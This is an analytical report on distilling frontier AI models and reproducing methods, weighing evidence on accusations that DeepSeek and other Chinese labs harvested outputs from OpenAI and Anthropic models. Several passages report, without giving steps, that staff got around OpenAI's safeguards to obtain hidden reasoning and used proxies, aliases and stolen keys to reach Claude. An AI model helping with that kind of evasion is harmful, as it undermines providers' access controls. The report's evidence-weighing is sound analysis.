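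Lambert replied that the Chinese labs aren't using the strongest American models as teachers during RL, since grading with them is messy and expensive and wouldn't help much. Lambert says the labs mostly use the teacher's answers in SFT and mid-training, to seed reasoning behavior. SFT supplied a much larger share of the improvement over the base model before labs scaled up RL, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important and expects that to continue.

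Rough arithmetic supports Lambert on grading. Microsoft's runs used up to 12,000 attempts per training step and lasted thousands of steps. The 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have been enough to grade about 12 steps at that scale. Cost seems to be less of an obstacle. If each attempt were 20,000 tokens long and the grader charged $5 per million input tokens, reading the attempts would cost about $1.2 million per thousand steps. A large lab could afford that for a short run, but it would have more trouble sending 240 billion tokens through a rival's API unnoticed.

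Thompson's argument is stronger for environments, if the teacher helps build them. Microsoft used AI models to set up its software projects and rewrite vague problem statements. It also had models create more than 150 simulated systems, for things like travel booking and inventory management, with 130,000 tasks in them. A follower could pay to use a frontier model for the same kind of work, although a good open-weight model might be enough.

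But even a lab that only wants to copy a teacher's agentic behavior needs environments for the teacher to work in. Raoof and colleagues ran their teacher inside isolated computer systems to collect examples. The requirements are looser for copying, though, because SFT can work without the reliable score for every attempt that RL depends on. Microsoft found that including traces with wrong answers made little difference.

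### Which parts of agentic skill can a lab copy?

The strongest evidence that RL doesn't protect a model from distillation comes from Microsoft's attempt to train a model without a teacher. Its RL runs sometimes became unstable and collapsed. To continue, the company trained a fresh copy of the model by SFT on reasoning traces from the earlier run. About a million traces were enough to match the model that generated them, and using far more helped little. At 20,000 tokens per trace and $15 per million tokens, a million traces would cost $300,000 through an API, slightly more than the cost of one day of Microsoft's largest RL job.

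A rival couldn't expect to do as well. Microsoft had complete reasoning traces from many stages of the RL run, and its student and teacher had very similar origins. When it used traces from only the final version, the student did less well once RL resumed, perhaps because the examples were less varied. A customer of an API usually sees only the finished model and, at best, a summary of its reasoning. If complete traces are what make an RL-trained model easy to copy, hiding them may protect the model more than using RL does.

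A student can learn the basics of agentic work, such as how to call tools, break a task into steps and decide when to run the tests, from relatively few examples. Ten thousand examples took Qwen3-8B from 2.7% to 15.9% on the three agentic tests. Reliability on long tasks seems harder to copy, because it depends on how the student handles its own mistakes. To learn this, the student needs either RL or a teacher that can respond to its attempts, and its developer needs chips to generate those attempts either way.

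Nobody has published a good measurement of how the work divides between the two. One way to get it would be to train many copies of the same base model with RL, using different amounts of compute. Half would start from the base model, and half would first go through SFT on a teacher's examples. For any target score, the saving would be

saving = compute needed with RL alone ÷ compute needed with SFT and RL

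The denominator should include the compute used to generate the teacher's examples if the aim is to measure overall efficiency, but not if it is to measure what a follower gains from someone else's chips. If the saving stayed around fivefold as the target score rose, distillation would make all the follower's RL compute about five times as effective. If the ratio fell toward one, the teacher would provide only a head start. If RL alone never reached the target, the teacher would have supplied something the follower couldn't get from that amount of compute.

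The researchers could then repeat the comparison for tasks of different lengths, and with and without the teacher's reasoning traces. They could also start each student just after one of its own mistakes and count how often it recovered. The comparison by Raoof and colleagues is a small version of this experiment, with one 8-billion-parameter model and a short RL run. Followers would need results from large models and long runs, which hardly anyone outside the big labs can afford.

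## How fast can a lab reproduce methods it did not invent, and what does that save?

Unlike distillation, fast-following needs none of the leader's outputs. In three well-documented cases, it took between four months and two years. It spares the follower much of the search for a method that works, but the follower still has to pay for its own training run and many of the experiments leading up to it.

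### How know-how spreads

A paper can describe a method in full, as DeepSeek's did for GRPO, its RL algorithm. Open weights reveal a model's exact design, but not its data or training procedure. Researchers who change jobs know unpublished details, including what their old lab tried without success. Hiring may well favor the leading labs, which pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

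Sometimes other labs learn only that something works. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, the others know it's possible and put serious effort into it. Epoch has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1.

GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, provides better evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up its imitators, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training software. Google and its sister lab DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but not realizing how useful such a model would be seems to have held them back.

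### Three cases

| Leader's model | Follower's model | Delay | Leader's final run | Follower's final run | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | 23 months | $12 million | $1.7 million | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, late 2020) | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington, July 2021) | 7 months | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 90.2 for the leader, 80.3 for the follower |
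| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4 months | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About equal |

The compute figures are outside estimates, from Rethink Priorities for GPT-3 and from Epoch AI for the other two.

Replicating GPT-3 took 23 months, which Rethink Priorities attributes mainly to the cost of compute and the shortage of people who had trained large models. Secrecy can't explain the delay, since most of the necessary insights were public. The OPT-175B project itself lasted only about 78 days. DeepMind, which had both the chips and the people, produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but delayed publication by an estimated nine months.

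Meta's final run cost a seventh as much as OpenAI's, but its newer chips were up to six times as efficient, so most of the saving came from waiting, not from copying. Knowing the answer didn't do away with trial and error either. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimates are $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. The final run was therefore about 24% of OpenAI's total and 28% of Meta's. (The totals are very rough. The range for GPT-3 is $15 million to $130 million.)

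AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind outlined the approach at a conference in late 2020 but didn't publish the details until July 2021. In the meantime, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues had five general design ideas to work from, as they report in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021). They tried many ways of combining these ideas, added a part that works directly on three-dimensional coordinates, and had a version in a public blind test by mid-May 2021.

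Their model, RoseTTAFold, beat every other system in that test but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that their chips' limited memory may partly explain the gap. DeepMind also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip. The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 100 for a perfect match.

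I wouldn't read much into RoseTTAFold's lower compute.

Epoch's estimate implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip. The chips' specialized matrix units are about four times as fast. If the training software used them equally well, RoseTTAFold took about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching the model four months after its announcement. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported results for both models. The four-month gap overstates DeepSeek's speed, because DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, including GRPO and an efficient base model, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

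The tenfold difference in compute is mostly a comparison between two base models, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek saved by copying o1. Epoch calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a case of distillation.

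The delay in reproducing a method seems to depend more on how much the follower has to add to what it already has than on how much the leader publishes. Replicating GPT-3 took a pretraining run that few organizations could afford, even though the method was published. A lab that already had a strong base model matched o1 with about $300,000 of further training.

### Rebuilding R1 from its paper

DeepSeek published R1's weights and an outline of its training, but not the training data or many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce it. Many of them distilled R1 rather than repeating its training. The Light-R1 project, for example, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 76,000 of R1's solutions. It scored 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

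Other teams tried to reproduce the RL itself. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes TinyZero, a Berkeley project that used minimal hardware to get a model to rethink its answers as R1-Zero does. A larger attempt, *DAPO* (2025), came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong eight weeks after R1's release. The researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% in DeepSeek's comparison run on the same base model.

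A series of fixes then took them to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The last fix added eight points by replacing problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because the model learns nothing from those. Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit, instead of penalizing them, added another six points. Loosening a limit on how far a token's probability can rise before the algorithm stops pushing it up added two more. The usual limit is a 20% increase, so a token that starts at a probability of 1% gets no further push after 1.2%.

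A later, fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* shows that this limit was one of the missing details. DeepSeek had let probabilities rise up to elevenfold in R1's first RL stage, a setting it describes as crucial. Outsiders had also guessed wrong about other settings. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL cost about $1 million, assuming that each update used 65,536 attempts. The actual number was 512, and the actual cost was about a fifth of the estimate.

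*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) did not need every missing detail. It used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and beat DeepSeek's comparison run in a tenth of the training steps. But both teams used a 32-billion-parameter model, so they matched DeepSeek's side experiment and not R1 itself, which scored 79.8%.

### Why better methods help both sides

Even instant copying wouldn't close a compute gap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More efficient training reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also produces a better model from the same amount of compute (the performance effect), which helps the leader as well.

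Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute, a follower has 1, and better methods triple training efficiency every year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency.

| Year | Units needed to match the leader's year-0 model | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Follower's, if methods arrive a year late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
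| 2 | 1.1 | 90 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 270 | 27 | 9 |

The second column shows the access effect. The follower passes 10, the leader's starting point, soon after year 2, but by then the leader is at about 100 and still has ten times as much. If growth is steady, the delay is

delay = time for methods to spread + ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With a tenfold gap and threefold growth, the second term is 2.1 years. Faster copying shortens only the first term.

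Actual delays are shorter because training compute also grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it grows about fourfold a year for notable models. If both labs keep that pace, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap means a delay of about 11 months. Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. Distillation could explain the shorter lag, but so could a gap in training compute that is smaller than the gap in total spending.

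The access effect can be fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year. Where performance on a task has a ceiling, followers can catch up completely. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a leader much of an advantage on that task.

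### What copying doesn't save

Epoch points out that a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during that time.

The follower also needs experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at both MiniMax and Zhipu, which suggests that copying hasn't made experiments unnecessary. The first DAPO run shows why, because a capable team using a published algorithm got less than two thirds of the way to the published score.

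However, experiments don't always need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have developed half of them with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. For the innovations that did take significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year.

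A count of innovations gives large and small ones equal weight, and the large ones may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both of these changes help more at larger scales.

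When a method's efficiency gains grow with scale, a follower who copies it benefits less than the leader does. If the method makes training eight times as efficient at the leader's scale but only four times at the follower's, a tenfold gap in effective compute becomes twentyfold. The evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying it to frontier models is a long extrapolation. Every major lab already uses transformers, which are one such method, so the concern is mainly about the next one.

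### Leaders copy too

DeepSeek has published several techniques that a richer lab could use, such as GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of long texts. A leading lab that adopts one gets the benefit across a much larger operation.

The leading American labs rarely describe how they build their models, so it is hard to tell how much they have taken from DeepSeek. Even if they copy freely, a lab that is behind has more to learn, so copying could still help it more than it helps them.

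### Has secrecy slowed followers down?

Leading labs publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They thought new methods were by then spreading mainly through people changing jobs.

Some developers have also become more reluctant to release weights. As of April 2026, Alibaba was keeping its best models closed, and Meta, once the most prominent advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first. Baidu, by contrast, became more open and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

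So far there is little sign that secrecy has made followers fall further behind. R1 followed o1 much faster than OPT-175B followed GPT-3, even though OpenAI had revealed far less about o1. In April 2026, Epoch described the lag of open models behind the frontier as roughly constant. Secrecy has delayed followers, as the settings missing from R1's paper did, but those delays lasted weeks or months.

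A constant lag is weak evidence, though, because it combines the effects of every way of catching up. Methods could be spreading more slowly while distillation makes up for it. Measuring the spread of methods directly would require knowing when a leading lab first got each one to work, and labs now tend to keep that secret too.

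## What was DeepSeek accused of, and what does the evidence show?

American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek of training its models without permission on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and later on those of Anthropic's and other companies' models. There is good evidence that DeepSeek's staff used American models in ways that broke their makers' terms. But nobody has publicly shown that R1's ability to reason came from those models.

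Proving the whole accusation requires showing that DeepSeek's staff had access to the teacher model, collected outputs suitable for training, and trained a particular model on them, and that this training made the model noticeably better. Most of the public evidence is about access.

### The first accusations

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, quickly alleged distillation, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg reported that the two companies were investigating. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Sacks nor the companies published that evidence.

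Gizmodo had little sympathy for OpenAI because OpenAI had itself taken content from across the web without permission. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, but it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

### What OpenAI told Congress in 2025

In April 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China reported that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts, paying through international banking channels to hide their identities. American industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that this had happened.

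The most specific evidence was a written statement from OpenAI. The company claimed that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to obtain reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, and that they had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also claimed that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases matched the behavior of OpenAI's models. The committee keeps the statement in its own files, so outsiders can't check the account records behind it. On these points, the committee's report mostly relays OpenAI's account and adds little independent confirmation.

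OpenAI also worded its accusation more carefully than the headlines did. It said the extracted reasoning "can be used" for distillation, but did not say that DeepSeek had trained R1 on it. It also told the committee that DeepSeek was the first company to release a model replicating OpenAI's reasoning models. That claim is about how quickly DeepSeek moved, and a lab can move quickly without copying anyone's outputs.

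People stated the accusation with more certainty as they repeated it. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the Republican majority stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. The committee's Democrats kept the word "likely" in their announcement of the same report, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). A year later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. By then, the public evidence about R1's training had hardly changed, except that DeepSeek had given its own account.

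### DeepSeek's account

On September 17, 2025, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and added no model-written text. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also denies deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when developers usually switch to their best data.

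DeepSeek's researchers told the R1 paper's referees that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the examples came instead from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through RL alone. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems, DeepSeek kept the correct and readable solutions, and V3 and human annotators rewrote them in a more conversational style. Fine-tuning the base model on these few thousand examples raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That gain suggests that even a modest amount of reasoning from OpenAI could have helped. But R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% without any such examples.

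DeepSeek tested a version of the objection that V3's base model had already picked up o1's style of reasoning from the web. It ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have learned from o1 because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. On the 2025 problems, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6%. The experiment shows that RL can start this kind of reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but it doesn't show how far RL can go, because Qwen2-Math-7B is far smaller and weaker than R1-Zero.

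Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that its recipe probably didn't need them. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 without OpenAI's examples, but they can't show that it did. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, considers it premature to draw conclusions about how DeepSeek's models work internally, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

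The denials also leave gaps. They cover the text used to pretrain V3 and the reasoning examples used for R1, but not the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples among the 800,000 in R1's main SFT set, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote V3's non-reasoning answers, but this leaves open what DeepSeek trained V2.5 on. The denials don't address OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering either.

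Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. It quotes a DeepSeek statement that the company obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with using only web pages and e-books, unless DeepSeek used the suppliers' data at other stages or for other models. A supplier could also have produced its data with ChatGPT without telling DeepSeek, though there is no evidence that any did.

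### Grading is not always training

DeepSeek openly used GPT-4o as a grader, at least for testing. In its R1 paper, it describes having GPT-4o judge whether models' answers were safe. One test had 1,120 questions and covered eight setups (four rival models, plus V3 and R1 with and without an outer safety filter). A multilingual version had 9,330 questions and covered six. That comes to about 65,000 judgments:

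1,120 × 8 + 9,330 × 6 = 64,940

So a company can send a rival's model a lot of grading work without training on any of it. These particular tests don't explain what Microsoft saw in 2024, because they included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. OpenAI also alleged filtering and transforming training data, which a safety test would not involve.

In the same tests, DeepSeek put more than 10,000 questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it had some way of using Claude even though Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially in China.

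### OpenAI's second warning

OpenAI wrote to the House committee again on February 12, 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs, according to a Reuters story in The News. OpenAI said it had seen users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its restrictions. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" and believed DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor.

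The memo is therefore mainly about conduct after R1. It supports the claim that DeepSeek's staff kept trying to get access, but it relies on account records that only OpenAI has. Some readers took it to prove much more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, titled its summary *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) and described DeepSeek as continuing to steal from ChatGPT.

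### 150,000 exchanges with Claude

Eleven days later, Anthropic gave the first public count. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. The accounts sent synchronized traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It hasn't published the records, but its attribution is more detailed than anything OpenAI has made public.

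Anthropic says DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning on a variety of tasks, had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and had it write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the alternatives to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Such training would make a model more acceptable to Chinese regulators but no more capable.

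Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible, and thought a small team had probably done the work without the knowledge of most of the people training DeepSeek's models. If each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, as Lambert assumed, the total would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set. Only some of those tokens would have been example answers.

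The volume of Claude's answers alone doesn't settle how much they helped DeepSeek, since a few thousand traces were enough to transform V3's base model. But that model hadn't yet been trained to reason. If DeepSeek collected Claude's answers after R1, it could already produce such traces with its own strong reasoning model, and a few more from Claude would have added much less. Anthropic doesn't date the DeepSeek campaign or name a model that DeepSeek trained on the results. The effect on the model as a whole was probably "negligible", though Claude could still have helped with a narrow skill that DeepSeek's models lacked.

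The count is also a minimum. It covers only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and only Claude.

### The American agencies' list of teachers

The strongest official claim came in September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list the skills involved, including legal work, creative writing and agentic functions.

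Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. The table lists each model's release date and the first DeepSeek release at least four weeks later, a generous minimum for collecting data and training on it.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek release at least four weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
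| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

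The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of models OpenAI released. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist by mid-2025, so they fall outside the period the agencies themselves gave. R1's last update, R1-0528, came out in May 2025, so those three models and Grok 4 can't have been used to train any version of it. The agencies may have used "V3" for the whole series up to V3.2, which would make their claim possible, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't have been used to train the models that started the dispute.

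The underlying claim may still be true even though the list is careless. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and they describe distillation by DeepSeek from at least late 2024, which fits what Microsoft reportedly saw. But for DeepSeek, they don't say how many exchanges took place, which accounts were involved, or how they know which outputs went into which model. Their total of billions of tokens covers six Chinese companies together.

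The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The published numbers don't support this for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs. The agencies add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

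### Can a model's text reveal its teacher?

Within days of V3's release, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. People have since cited similar slips, where a model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, as evidence of distillation. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's name if the developer doesn't filter out the answers that mention it.

But a model can also learn to call itself ChatGPT from the public web. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and in many of them the chatbot states its name. After pretraining on these pages, a model may well predict "ChatGPT" when asked which AI it is. Developers usually correct this in post-training by adding examples with the right name, but if they do it badly, the model still gives the wrong one. Google's Gemini, asked in Mandarin, once said it was the chatbot of the Chinese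 company Baidu, and few people would take that as proof that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

The amount of such text could be large. If 0.03% of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens came from ChatGPT, that would be 4.4 billion tokens, slightly more than the entire dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

What matters is how much more likely a sign is under deliberate distillation than under ordinary web training:

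odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign with distillation ÷ chance without it)

Suppose that 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT would call themselves ChatGPT at some point, and that 60% of models trained only on the recent web would too. (These numbers are made up.) Someone who began with even odds and then saw a model call itself ChatGPT should raise the chance of distillation only from 50% to 57%.

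Comparisons of word frequencies have the same weakness. An analyst counts how often a model uses certain words and phrases, then looks for the closest match among other models. Even a real match can arise because both models were trained on the same web pages, or because similar training rewarded similar behavior. For example, partway through its RL training, R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. DeepSeek also chose some of R1's style. It had annotators rewrite reasoning in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we".

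OpenAI's claim about matching phrases could be stronger than this, because only OpenAI can compare R1 with o1's hidden reasoning, but it hasn't published the comparison.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure distillation from such signs. They looked for contradictions in models' responses about their own identity, and measured how similar different models' responses were. Most well-known models, open and closed, showed a high degree of distillation by these measures, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

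The other main finding makes the results difficult to use as evidence against any particular company. Base models, which have had only pretraining, scored higher than post-trained models. Developers do most of their deliberate distillation in post-training, so if the score mainly measured that, post-trained models should have scored higher. Perhaps the score largely reflects AI text from the web, or perhaps post-training hides the signs by giving models a new name and style. In either case, we can't tell from a high score how the AI text got into the model.

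OpenAI could run a better test on its own. It presumably has records of the reasoning that the suspected accounts obtained. Because R1's weights are public, OpenAI could compute the probability R1 assigns to those exact passages and compare it with the probability for similar passages that o1 wrote but never sent to anyone. If DeepSeek trained on the first group, R1 should assign it a higher probability. Ordinary web text couldn't easily explain the difference, because o1's hidden reasoning wasn't on the web. The test might miss passages that DeepSeek had heavily rewritten, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

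### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3's pretraining data included text from OpenAI's models | Shown | DeepSeek acknowledges it |
| DeepSeek used GPT-4o and Claude | Shown | It reports testing with both |
| DeepSeek's staff broke American companies' terms to collect training material | Plausible, with strong support | OpenAI and Anthropic each report it from their own records, which remain private |
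| DeepSeek trained the original R1 on OpenAI's hidden reasoning | Plausible | OpenAI alleges that staff obtained it, and DeepSeek denies training on it |
| DeepSeek trained later V3 models on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plausible | The dates fit V3.2, but the agencies published no proof |
| R1's reasoning ability came mainly from OpenAI's models | Unsupported | R1-Zero scored nearly as well on AIME without reasoning examples |
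| Distillation is the core of DeepSeek's development | Unsupported | The only published count is small |
| DeepSeek trained the original V3 or R1 on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Impossible | Neither teacher existed yet |

The claim that DeepSeek used OpenAI's hidden reasoning to build R1 is the hardest to assess. DeepSeek had a motive, and OpenAI says DeepSeek's staff had the material. But R1-Zero gave DeepSeek its own source of reasoning traces, so it had less need for OpenAI's by the time it built R1. The case would be much stronger for an earlier stage, when DeepSeek was still working out what good reasoning looked like. Its researchers could have found a few hundred of o1's traces useful to study, even if they never trained a model on them.

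## How large were the distillation campaigns of 2026, and how much did they contribute?

Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers in February 2026, and about 190 million to five in September. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this traffic improved their models, and a campaign's size is a poor guide to its effect.

### Anthropic's counts

An exchange seems to mean one request and Claude's response to it. The February figures come from the announcement in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The June figure comes from a June 10 letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The rest come from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

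| Published | Developer | Period counted | Exchanges (million) | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 0.15 | – |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 | – |
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 | – |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 | 250,000 |
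| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 | 20,000 |

The September figures add up to 189.9 million exchanges, or "nearly 200 million" in press reports such as Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). That total combines counts covering two weeks with counts covering three months. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, though its count was only about half as large. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges were about 80 times its February count, but they came too late to help train V4, which it released in April.

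The two Alibaba counts very probably overlap. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether the September count includes the one in the June letter, but its September report covers campaigns it found after the February announcement, which would include the campaign in the letter. The September count also covers 36 of the letter's 45 days. If the traffic was even, about 23 million of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges happened on those 36 days, and Alibaba's total from April 22 to the end of July is about 157 million. Adding the two counts gives 180 million, which is probably too high.

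If the counts overlap in this way, Alibaba's traffic averaged about 2.3 million exchanges a day after June 5, more than three times the earlier rate. Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

The counts also miss labs that get Claude's text without sending any requests. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediary services that log users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that it exists to collect training data. Anthropic gives no count for either company.

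### How Anthropic linked the traffic to companies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Labs there usually get access through proxy services, known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts using false identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and stolen login keys.

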